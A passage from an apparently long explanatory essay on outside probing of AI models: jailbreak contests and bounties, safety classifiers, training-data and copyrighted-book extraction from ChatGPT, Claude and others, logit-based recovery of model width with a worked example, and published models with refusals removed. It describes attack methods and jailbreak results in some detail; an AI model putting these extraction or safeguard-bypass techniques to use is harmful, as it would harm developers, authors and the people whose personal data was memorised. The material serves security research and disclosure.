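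The instructions Liu got from Bing's chatbot were in its system prompt, but Weiss's text wasn't in Claude's. Claude had apparently memorised it in training, as GPT-2 had memorised web pages. This made the text harder to verify, because a language model can easily invent a plausible document. However, Weiss got the same text repeatedly and other users reproduced matching pieces of it, which would be unlikely if Claude had invented it. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, then confirmed that Anthropic had used such a document in training. She said the recovered versions weren't always fully accurate but were mostly faithful, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Confirms Claude 4.5 ‘Soul’ Text Came From Internal Training Guide*. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Confirms ‘Soul Document’ Used to Train Claude 4.5 Opus Character* (2025) dates the confirmation to about a week after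 the model's release.

Anthropic published a full version on 21 January 2026 under the name "constitution", with a licence that lets anyone reuse it. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts its length at over 35,000 tokens, about two and a half times the length of the text Weiss recovered. He adds that the Opus 4.5 system prompt, which Anthropic had already published, is less than a tenth the length of the constitution. A user would have learned much more about how Anthropic shapes its model from the text Weiss recovered than from the system prompt.

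Weiss clearly prompted Anthropic to confirm the document, but the company may have planned to publish it before anyone recovered the text. Particle.news reports that in December Anthropic was still revising the document and expected to release a fuller version soon. Weiss still gave outsiders a version about seven weeks early, which they can now compare with the one Anthropic published.

### Do jailbreakers make models safer?

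Developers have used what jailbreakers find. Inie and colleagues write that a few enthusiasts' collections of prompts became a resource for developers, who urgently needed people who could test their models. Professional red teamers told the researchers that they had built their methods partly from what they saw on Twitter. After its public challenge, Anthropic said it would use the successful attacks to improve its classifiers.

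The classifiers seem to work. In automated tests with 10,000 jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet without them and 4.4% with them. A prototype had refused too many harmless questions, but the improved version raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, a difference that could be chance. It increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the later system refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic and checks conversations with a fortieth of the computing power a simpler design needs. Nobody has measured how much of this progress Anthropic's staff would have made without outsiders.

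Fixing one jailbreak often leaves others of the same kind. Role-play, the basis of DAN in early 2023, was still among the most successful approaches in Anthropic's challenge two years later. Attacks from the Gray Swan contest also worked on models outside the contest, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers kept 4,700 of the best attacks as a permanent test, in which most agents committed nearly every kind of violation within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger and more capable models were not consistently harder to break. Since one template can work on several companies' products, a developer that fixes its own model without disclosing the attack leaves the others exposed.

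Newer models appear to be harder to jailbreak with old methods. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports tests by 0DIN, a company that pays people for jailbreaks, in which 130 known jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. The count for Fable 5 is a minimum, because Anthropic withdrew the model before 0DIN had finished testing. The tests also covered only known jailbreaks, so a low count is weak evidence that a model resists new ones.

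The withdrawal of Fable 5 shows how much can depend on what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic had given the model safeguards against use in cyberattacks, and Pliny soon claimed to have bypassed them. Schneier (2026) accepted in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that someone had bypassed the restriction. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Anthropic denied this, saying it had found no evidence of anyone defeating its strongest safeguards to produce truly dangerous material. Both could be right, because a prompt can stop a model from refusing while the classifiers around it still block the most harmful answers.

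On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and a related model, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The company said officials had given it only spoken evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who helped establish bug bounties, said she was the only outside expert to have read the research behind the order, and that it described an ordinary request to fix faulty code (Lyons, 2026, *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt*). If her account is right, the government mistook a normal use of the model for a jailbreak. That would be an easy mistake to make, since a programmer repairing a security flaw and a criminal exploiting it both have to find it first.

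Anthropic has proposed a scale for grading how severe jailbreaks are, so that companies and governments can describe them in the same terms. This would help, but the scale needs outside reviewers who can disagree with it, because Anthropic's own product is being graded. The company has asked for criticism of the proposal and invited researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

Contests also leave out much of what matters in a real attack. Anthropic points out two ways its challenge was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in practice it could investigate suspicious accounts and update its defences. But the challenge was harder in that it asked for answers to all eight questions, when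 someone planning a crime might need only one. Contests on a company's servers also don't cover people who train the refusals out of an open-weight model, or state hackers, who have no reason to enter.

Payment rules affect which flaws people look for. Gray Swan's contest rewarded participants for the number and speed of their successful attacks and for being the first to break each model, so they had good reason to reuse a template that worked. This produced plenty of data about common attacks. A prize for universal jailbreaks, by contrast, may lead a participant who finds a narrow but dangerous flaw to keep working on it in the hope of the full reward instead of reporting it at once. If only the first finder gets paid, the second has little reason to report the same flaw, and the developer doesn't learn how easy it is to find.

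OpenAI chooses who can take part in its bounties for biological risks, and participants sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. In July 2025, OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got answers to ten dangerous questions, and it repeated the offer for GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) asked for answers to only five. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and private and raised the reward to $50,000. OpenAI didn't say in the announcement whether anyone had won the earlier prize, so outsiders can't tell whether it doubled the reward because nobody could claim it or because it wanted to attract better testers.

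There is good reason to keep a working jailbreak for biological weapons secret, but there seems to be less reason to stop participants from saying how many people tried, how long they spent and how many succeeded. Anthropic published these figures for its challenge, including the success that embarrassed it, without printing the winning prompts. It also runs a standing bounty, and its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* lists as one aim a single legitimate channel for reporting jailbreaks that are already public. People who want recognition, or who distrust the companies, will still prefer to post what they find, even though they risk a ban and have little legal protection. A public post helps anyone who wants to misuse the model until the developer fixes the flaw, but it also lets other people check whether the fix works. Under OpenAI's terms, a tester who finds that a fix has failed may tell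 only OpenAI.

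## Researchers recover hidden parts of commercial models and take open ones apart, from 2023

Academic security researchers usually tell the developer about a flaw, wait about 90 days and then publish, unlike jailbreakers who post it at once. Researchers published two attacks on OpenAI's commercial models this way in 2023 and 2024, one that recovered text from the training data and one that recovered part of the network.

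### Memorised text in ChatGPT

On 11 July 2023, while working on another project, Google DeepMind researcher Milad Nasr noticed that a certain kind of input made ChatGPT produce strange text. Nearly three weeks later, his group found that long stretches of it matched a public collection of training text, according to *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the group's own account. Other people came across the same behaviour in early August but, like Nasr at first, didn't recognise the text as training data.

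Until then ChatGPT had looked unusually safe, because the method that recovered 604 passages from GPT-2 in 2020 seemed to fail on it. Only 0.02% of the tokens ChatGPT produced belonged to a 50-token run that matched existing web text, compared with 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related OpenAI model that isn't built for conversation. With the new input, ChatGPT reproduced training text about 150 times as often. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* reports that the group recovered more than 10,000 different passages for $200 in queries.

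OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so the researchers compared ChatGPT's output with nine terabytes of text from four public datasets. They counted a match only if at least 50 tokens in a row were identical. They chose that threshold by checking news articles written too late to be in the datasets. Apart from quotations, these articles never shared more than 25 tokens in a row with the older text, and the researchers doubled that number to be safe. Their count is a minimum, because the four datasets don't include everything OpenAI used. When they searched Google by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150 of them online, but only 70 were in the datasets.

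The recovered text included computer code, whole poems and a website's terms of service. Of 15,000 outputs checked, 16.9% contained memorised personal information, such as phone numbers and email addresses. Authors have since used extraction to look for their own books, in support of lawsuits.

The researchers could only roughly estimate how much more text ChatGPT had memorised. One statistical method estimates the total from how often new queries produce passages already seen, since frequent repeats suggest that few remain to be found. It gave a minimum of 1.5 million passages of 50 tokens. But ChatGPT had produced 93% of the recovered strings only once, and on GPT-Neo 6B, an open model, the method needed about 500 million examples before its estimate stabilised. The researchers therefore preferred to estimate ChatGPT's total by comparing it with GPT-Neo. If ChatGPT followed the same pattern,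 it would have memorised hundreds of millions of such passages, or about a gigabyte of text. This assumes that two quite different models behave alike, so the figure is only a rough indication of scale.

The group also ran the standard test for memorisation, and the result was more worrying. The researchers gave ChatGPT all but the end of each of the 1,000 longest strings they had recovered and let it continue. ChatGPT completed 3.5% of them word for word, while gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct completed 75%. ChatGPT's training as a polite assistant had hidden most of the memorised text without removing it, so an auditor who used the standard test would have missed it. The researchers conclude that the base model, the version that exists before this extra training, also needs testing, but usually only the developer has it.

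They sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. OpenAI could easily block the particular input, for example with a filter, but the memorised text would still be in the weights, and someone could reach it another way. Nasr, Rando and colleagues also stress the limits of existing safeguards in the peer-reviewed version, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (2025).

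### How logits reveal a model's width

A language model passes a list of numbers from layer to layer as it works. The length of this list, d, is the model's width. Developers of closed models often keep it secret, because wider models tend to have more parameters. At the last step, the model multiplies the list, h, by a table of weights, W, which has one row of d weights for each token in the vocabulary. The result is the logits:

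z = W·h

A language model's vocabulary is usually much larger than its width. LLaMA 7B, an open-weight model from Meta, has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Its 32,000 logits come from only 4,096 numbers, so they can't vary independently. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this fact to measure the width of commercial models.

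A toy model with five tokens and a width of 2 answers three prompts, for which h is (1, 2), (2, 1) and (4, 5).

| Token | Row of W | Logit, prompt 1 | Logit, prompt 2 | Logit, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| train | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| is | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| late | (2, −1) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| again | (1, −2) | −3 | 0 | −6 |

For "late" and the first prompt, the logit is 2 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = 0. A prober who can see the three columns of logits but not W or h would notice that in every row the third logit is the second plus twice the first. However many more prompts she tries, each new column will be a mixture of the first two. The table's rank is the largest number of columns that can be chosen so that none is a mixture of the others. Here it is 2, the same as the width.

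Real logits contain small rounding errors, so no column is an exact mixture. The prober therefore uses singular value decomposition, which breaks the table into independent patterns and measures the strength of each, called its singular value. The toy table's singular values are about 14.2, 3.3 and 0. In a real model the values after the d-th are tiny instead of zero, so the prober collects more than d columns and looks for the steepest drop. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. The researchers attribute the difference of one to the way the model rescales its numbers.

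The same logits also give her a version of W. If she simply uses the first two columns as her own table, the row for "the" is (1, 2), for "train" (2, 1) and for "late" (0, 3). These are the true rows multiplied by a 2-by-2 matrix G, whose columns are the hidden lists (1, 2) and (2, 1). She doesn't know G, and the logits can't tell her, because

W·h = (W·G)·(G⁻¹·h)

Her table produces the same logits as the real one if the hidden lists change to match. It is like a street map with a tilted and stretched grid, where every street is present but has different coordinates. Carlini and colleagues prove that for ordinary transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, nobody can recover W exactly from logits alone.

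### Five OpenAI models

Commercial services didn't provide complete sets of logits, but the group could work them out using the settings available at the time. OpenAI gave permission in advance for tests on five models.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
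| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were right and asked the researchers not to publish the last two, which belonged to models it was still selling. For ada and babbage, the researchers also compared their recovered tables with the real ones. After they allowed for G, the typical error was below 0.001, while a table of random numbers was off by about 0.02 in the same comparison on open models. To protect the weights, the researchers did not recover W for the other three models. They also deleted the data they had collected.

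They had practised on six open models, where the method appeared to fail only once. It gave a width of 757 for the smallest GPT-2, whose published width is 768. The researchers checked the model's public weights and found that it really uses only 757 of its 768 dimensions. With a closed model, they would have had to ask the developer about such a discrepancy.

Keeping the two widths secret achieved little. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently found the same weakness and estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's width at about 4,096, for less than $1,000 in queries. OpenAI didn't publicly confirm that figure, so it may not be the one the company wanted withheld. Carlini and colleagues cite the two discoveries as a reason to publish, because if two groups of academics found the flaw, someone with worse intentions could too.

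### OpenAI and Google change their APIs

The attack depended on a setting called logit bias, which lets a customer raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Customers used it, for instance, to limit a model to a fixed set of answers. Anthropic had never offered this setting, so its models weren't vulnerable to the attack.

Carlini's group had thought of the basic method in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when it realised the method would work on commercial APIs. It notified the companies in December. According to the group's blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google changed its API after the 90-day notice period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both companies limited queries that combined logit bias with log-probabilities. The attack is still possible without the combination, but the paper estimates that it costs ten times as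 much.

The change also took a useful feature away from honest customers. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that after 3 March the logit_bias setting still influenced which token the model picked but no longer changed the log-probabilities it returned. The user had relied on those changed values to compare the scores of a few chosen tokens, and asked whether there was a workaround.

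Finlayson and colleagues had argued against closing the gap. The pattern of mixtures in a model's logits is different for every model, so it works as a signature. A customer who can read it can check which model a company is serving and whether the company has changed that model without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) proposes using log-probabilities for this kind of monitoring, because other audit methods cost too much to run regularly across many services. A developer that withholds the scores to protect its secrets also becomes harder to audit.

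The scores that remained still revealed the number format a model uses for its logits. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues worked this out from only 20 log-probabilities returned by one query. They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32 bits per number, and the newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used 16.

By 2026 most providers returned only the log-probability of the token the model had chosen, and no longer offered logit bias. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, show that a prober can still estimate a model's width, and can estimate its number of layers and parameters from how long it takes to begin its reply. In tests on 32 open models, the width estimates were off by 23% on average, but were exactly right for four models and within 10% for 12. For models with more than three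 billion parameters, the estimates of layers and parameters were off by about 53%.

Ellis and colleagues conclude that providers haven't restricted their APIs enough to hide these details, but judged by cost, the restrictions have worked rather well. Their method needs more than 200 billion tokens for a model with billions of parameters. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, that costs more than $200,000 for an approximate answer, whereas Carlini's group paid at most $800 for an exact one.

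None of these methods recovered the rest of the network. For LLaMA 7B, W would contain 4,096 × 32,000 numbers (about 131 million), or roughly 2% of the model. The argument about rank applies only to the last step, because that step is a plain multiplication. Earlier layers include nonlinear operations, and any one of them stops the method. The group answers "Probably not" when asked whether the attack could extend to a whole model. Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical use for the stolen layer, and leave open whether such attacks threaten developers more than ordinary distillation does.

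### What a copy of the weights allows

Someone who studies an open-weight model doesn't need to infer W, because it is in the file she downloaded. She can also read h after every layer, not just the last. Each layer adds to this list of numbers without changing its length, so she can multiply the list by W after any layer to see which token the model would choose if it stopped there. Researchers call this method the logit lens.

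Suppose the toy model has several layers, and the list after an early one is (1, 2). The table shows that the highest logit at that point is 3, for "is". If later layers add (2, −3), the final list is (3, −1) and its logits are 3, −1, 2, 7 and 5, so the model now chooses "late". Because W only multiplies and adds, the researcher can score the added part separately. It contributed 7 to "late" and −1 to "is", so the later layers changed the model's choice. A real model also rescales the list before the last step. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that in studies of how models recall facts, a single layer often supplies most of the increase for the correct answer.

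The method can mislead. Training teaches a model to produce readable numbers only at the end, so readings from early layers can be poor. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which examines how models choose between the Latin alphabet and other scripts, used the method only on the last ten layers. It also treats a reading as a sign of what information is present, without assuming that the model uses it. To test whether the model does, a researcher has to change the numbers and see whether the answer changes.

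*What do your logits know?* (2026) compares the information in a model's written answer, its highest logits and its internal lists. Even for a yes-or-no question, someone with access to just the logits for "yes" and "no" can get slightly more information than the written answer contains.

Public weights also help people check commercial services. Many companies sell access to Meta's Llama models, and customers can compare the answers they get with those of the original. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites a test of 31 such services, 11 of which gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's own weights. Outsiders can't run this test on a closed model because they have no original to compare with.

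### Models without refusals

People with a model's weights can also change it permanently, by training it further or editing the weights directly. Companies do this to adapt a model to their own work, while others do it to remove the model's refusals and then publish the result.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 such models published on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, between January 2024 and early March 2026. At least 1,055 accounts produced them. Of these accounts, 61% published a single model, while 22 made 31% of the total. Other accounts compress the models so that they run on home computers. 10a Labs found 8,164 of these compressed copies, and three accounts made 52% of them. The busiest takes requests from the public, and its request page has about 3,000 discussions.

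Removing a model's refusals used to take some knowledge of how the networks work. In late 2025 someone released a program that automates the job, and the number of new models with refusals removed rose from about 89 a month to about 338. The number of apps built on these models had started to rise several months earlier, when the repackaged copies became easier to install. Convenience apparently matters more to users than a wider choice of models.

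The 10a Labs figures count pages on a website, so two of them may hold the same weights. The totals for each category also depend on how GPT-5 sorted the pages. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) earlier reported a much higher count of 17,104 models. It searched for words such as "uncensored" and for the names of popular models, and some of the models it found still refused requests. 10a Labs began with a similar number, 17,727 pages, but discarded about 30% of them as irrelevant, and most of the rest were copies.

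It's harder to tell what people want the models for. 10a Labs found 1,643 apps on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that use or recommend one. General chatbots made up 37%, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs 16% each. 10a Labs classed 25% of the apps as openly malicious, meaning they were designed for hacking, fraud or similar purposes. The other 75% could be used for good or bad purposes. Businesses can also make money from these models. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned a version without refusals from a well-known producer and offers it to customers.

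About 41% of the models and copies have between three and eight billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. Models of that size are less capable than frontier models, so removing their refusals helps a criminal less than jailbreaking a frontier model would. But the removal is permanent, and no developer can patch it. Since data collection ended, one of the three busiest repackagers has disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies, about a ninth of those counted.

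The people who do this care little about which country the original developer is from. Chinese models were the starting point for 1% of new entries in early 2024 and have accounted for roughly half since the spring of 2025. 10a Labs attributes the rise mainly to the wide availability of Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

### Why academics study open models

Many of the questions that interest academics concern closed models, which far more people use, but most experiments in this field begin with open models, and some use only those. Academics need results that others can repeat, and a company can change or withdraw a closed model in the middle of a project. OpenAI has since retired ada and babbage, so nobody can repeat the tests on them. An open model stays the same for as long as researchers keep the file, and they can publish every number they find.

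Most importantly, a researcher working on an open model can check whether she is right. Carlini's group knew the true widths of its six practice models, and Nasr's began with nine models whose training data was public. Nasr's tests showed that the 2020 method had worked far better than it had seemed to at the time, when people had to confirm each passage with a web search. When a computer checked every output against the training data, the same method turned up hundreds of thousands of passages per model.

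Academics also want results about widely used products, so they have good reason to develop a method on open models and then try it on a famous one. Rivalry may be another motive. Seven of the ten people who extracted ChatGPT's training data worked at Google DeepMind, as did nine of the 14 who measured OpenAI's models. OpenAI still cooperated with both groups, and one of its employees co-wrote the second paper.

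A finding from open models is more likely to hold for closed ones if it follows from a design they share. Nearly all language models share the design that links logits to width, and the link held for all five OpenAI models. Findings about behaviour are less likely to carry over, because each developer trains its models differently. The 2020 extraction method worked on every open model that Nasr's group tried but seemed to fail on ChatGPT. The group's new method worked on ChatGPT but on none of the other commercial models tested. It also made LLaMA 7B produce odd text, but none of that text came from the training data.

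Li used open-weight models to estimate the size of closed ones. A model can't work out an obscure fact, such as the year a minor museum opened, so it has to store it, and larger models can store more. Li tested models on 1,400 factual questions, measured how scores rose with size across 93 open-weight models, and applied that relationship to the closed models' scores. The estimates could plausibly be about three times too high or too low, so a model estimated at one trillion parameters could have anywhere from 330 billion to three trillion.

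Two further problems affect only the closed models. Some refuse to answer questions about little-known people, which makes them look smaller than they are. Others may be larger than any open model, and the relationship might not hold beyond the sizes Li could test. Estimates for these larger models depend most on the hardest questions, so a few questions with wrong or ambiguous answers could shift an estimate a long way. OpenAI told Carlini's group whether the width it measured was right, but Li has no such confirmation because the leading closed developers don't publish their models' sizes. Li also looks at whether two models give the same wrong answers, which can reveal that they are related. Other researchers use similar comparisons to investigate whether one company trained its model on another's.

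## Developers who scraped the web are probed by those they scraped, from 2023

Researchers study text that models have memorised to learn how models work, while authors and publishers look for it as evidence that a developer used their writing without paying. Developers gathered most of that writing with crawlers, programs that fetch a web page, save its text and follow its links to more pages.

### From web page to training set

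Developers run some crawlers themselves, such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot. Another belongs to Common Crawl, which has kept a public archive of web pages since 2008. Developers usually train on filtered versions of the archive, without duplicates and menus. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) puts the archive's share of the training text at over 80% for both GPT-3 and Meta's Llama. Several developers also used Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books.

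A website's owner can ask crawlers to stay away by posting a file called robots.txt, which names the crawlers and the pages they shouldn't fetch. The convention dates from the 1990s, and following it is voluntary. OpenAI didn't announce until August 2023, after it had trained GPT-4, that website owners could use robots.txt to keep its crawler, GPTBot, away. Many sites' terms of service also forbid scraping, but a crawler can read a public page without anyone clicking "I agree", so it's less clear that the terms bind the crawler's owner.

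Website owners soon began to block AI crawlers. *Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 study of 14,000 websites, found that about 5% had changed their robots.txt files to do so, according to 404 Media. Among the most actively maintained sources, the figure was 28%. More recent counts come from Bouchaud and Ramaciotti; from *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, by IPTC, a standards body for the news industry; and from Zyte, which sells web-scraping tools.

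| Source | Sites | Share refusing AI crawlers |
|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, September 2025 | Million most visited | 10.6% block GPTBot |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, September 2025 | Thousand most visited | 25.2% block GPTBot |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, September 2025 | 3,668 news outlets | 34.2% block GPTBot |
| IPTC, 2026 | About 500 publishers | 38.1% block GPTBot, 49.1% at least one AI crawler |
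| Zyte, 2026 | 11,100 popular pages | 12.7% name an AI crawler, a further 27.2% refuse all automated visitors |

Of the news outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55.4% block GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. In FineWeb, a widely used filtered version of Common Crawl, the share of text from highly rated outlets fell from 0.46% in the 2020 release to 0.26% in the 2025 one. Blocking may explain part of the fall, though other changes in the collection could also have caused it.

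Many sites blocked crawlers only after the crawlers had collected their text. Over a fifth of the pre-2024 Common Crawl text in FineWeb's educational subset came from sites that now bar Common Crawl from those same pages. Blocking a crawler doesn't remove the copies it has already saved.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two 2025 studies that found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl followed robots.txt. Programs that fetch a page to answer a user's question follow it less consistently. PPC Land (2026) summarises a report by TollBit, a content-licensing company, that found that about 15% of such programs identified in Europe reached pages that sites had told them not to fetch.

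A site can also block a crawler at the network level, whether or not the crawler reads the file. Cloudflare, which carries more than 20% of the web, has blocked AI training crawlers by default on new domains since mid-2025. The company argues in Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear's *Content Independence Day, one year on* that blocking gave publishers bargaining power, and counts more than 50 licensing agreements with AI companies since 2023. Cloudflare has an interest in that conclusion because it sells the blocking. But Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also found that some newspapers, including the Washington Post and Le Monde, admitted OpenAI's crawlers under a licence and blocked other companies' crawlers, which protects access the newspapers can sell.

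### Newspapers question ChatGPT

In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft. It filed 100 examples with its complaint in which GPT-4 was given part of a Times article and continued the text almost word for word. OpenAI answered in February 2024 that the Times had paid someone to "hack" its products, needed tens of thousands of attempts, and used deceptive prompts that broke the terms of service. It described reproducing articles in this way as a rare bug. A lawyer for the Times replied that the paper had simply used OpenAI's products to look for evidence of copying.

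If the Times needed thousands of tries to get ChatGPT to reproduce its articles, few readers are likely to use it as a free copy of the paper. But GPT-4 could hardly have produced long passages of old articles by chance, however many tries it took.

The court hasn't yet decided whether the Times manipulated the product. In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein refused to dismiss several of the publishers' claims (Diab 2026, *The Missing Fair Use Argument in the Copyright Battle Over AI Summaries*). At that stage a judge must assume the facts alleged in the complaint are true, so he didn't need to rule on how typical the examples were. In January 2026 he upheld an order requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. The publishers wanted them partly to answer the hacking accusation, because they should show whether ChatGPT reproduces articles for users who aren't gathering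 evidence for a lawsuit.

OpenAI has since asked Stein to rule that its training was fair use, an exception in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. He had not yet ruled in early November 2026, when the publishers were claiming rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

Stein dismissed one claim, over ChatGPT's summaries of articles by the Center for Investigative Reporting. He found the summaries differed from the originals in style, length and sentence structure. The ruling gives publishers a reason to look for exact text, since a summary may not count as a copy even if it draws readers away.

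The Indian news agency ANI told ChatGPT to reproduce its articles "exactly" but didn't get one verbatim copy, as The Decoder's *Delhi High Court hands OpenAI a win* reports. Most of the articles ANI cited were published after the models were trained, so ChatGPT had probably looked them up online. The Delhi court refused an interim ban. Anyone who wants to prove memorisation has to choose text published before the model was trained and make sure the model isn't searching the web.

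### Whole books from open models

A publisher testing a closed model has to prompt it repeatedly and count the successes, but a researcher with an open-weight model can directly calculate the chance that it will produce a passage. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues did this for 200 books and 14 models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). They cut each book into overlapping stretches of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50 and computed the probability that it would produce the other 50 exactly.

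That probability is the product of the probabilities of the 50 tokens. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 90%, the passage's probability is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. At 80% per token, it is about one in 70,000. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if its probability reached 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. They tested this threshold on books published after the Llama models' training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to it.

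For each model, the table gives the share of each book that lies within passages the model would produce at least once in 100 tries, or at least once in two. Meta and EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, trained all three models on Books3, which contains both books.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, 1 in 100 | *Harry Potter*, 1 in 2 | *Sandman Slim*, 1 in 100 | *Sandman Slim*, 1 in 2 |
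|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, so a developer can truthfully call memorisation rare, but it had memorised practically all of *Harry Potter* and *1984*. Richard Kadrey is suing Meta, which trained Llama on his novel *Sandman Slim*. On these results, he would struggle to show that Llama stores the book.

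Larger models generally memorised more, but models of similar size also differed. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 6% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% for DeepSeek V1 67B. Neither Chinese company has said whether it used Books3.

The prober has to supply the text before each 50-token passage, so the passages don't add up to a readable book. The researchers therefore tried *Harry Potter* again, giving Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of the first chapter. They inserted the chapter headings, but the model otherwise continued from its own previous output. It produced nearly the entire 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

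### Whole books from commercial models

Commercial models refuse some requests for copyrighted text, and filters may stop others. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four commercial models in August and September 2025. The researchers mostly chose books that Llama had memorised, and counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

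| Model | Jailbreak needed? | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of continuing the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude also produced almost all of *1984* and of two books that are out of copyright. Most of the other experiments on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. The experiments recovered nothing from a novel published in July 2025, too late for any of the models to have trained on it.

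Ahmed and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking, because they used different settings for each model and usually report the best run. GPT-4.1, for example, refused to go on after the first chapter, so its 4.0% partly measures its willingness to continue. When the researchers started again at later chapters, they recovered more text. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that further training can also bring back word-for-word recall in models that refuse to give long excerpts, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

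Ahmed and colleagues notified the four developers in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. At the end of that period, the method still worked on some of the systems.

### What a recovered book proves

A long, nearly exact passage in a model's output is very strong evidence that the training data contained the text, but weaker evidence of where the developer got it. Models from four companies reproduced famous lines from *Beloved*, probably because many websites quote them. A whole novel is harder to explain through quotations, but the developer could still have got it from a bought copy, a pirate library or a web page where someone had posted it illegally.

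If the model can't search the web, the passage must also be in its weights in some form. That doesn't settle whether the weights are legally a copy. GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians, sued OpenAI in Germany, and the court ruled that both the text memorised in a model and the text it produces can infringe copyright. OpenAI has appealed. American courts have so far been unreceptive to the idea that a model is itself an infringing work. Cooper and colleagues point out that if those courts accepted it, every download of Llama 3.1 70B could count as a distribution of *Harry Potter*.

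Recovering a book from a model doesn't show that ordinary users receive it. Few people would pay $120 to extract a slightly faulty copy of a novel they could buy for much less. Cooper and colleagues think the case against a developer is stronger if simple prompts produce the text, and that someone who makes thousands of attempts should bear some of the responsibility. By that standard, the results for Gemini and Grok count more against their developers than the fuller copy from Claude does against its developer.

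Failing to extract a book from a model proves little, because the model may have memorised the book but not reproduce it when prompted. It may also have been trained on the book without memorising it, as Llama was with *Sandman Slim*. Because memorisation varies by book and by model, each author would need evidence about a particular book in a particular model, which makes it harder for authors to sue over memorisation as a group.

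### What the courts have rewarded

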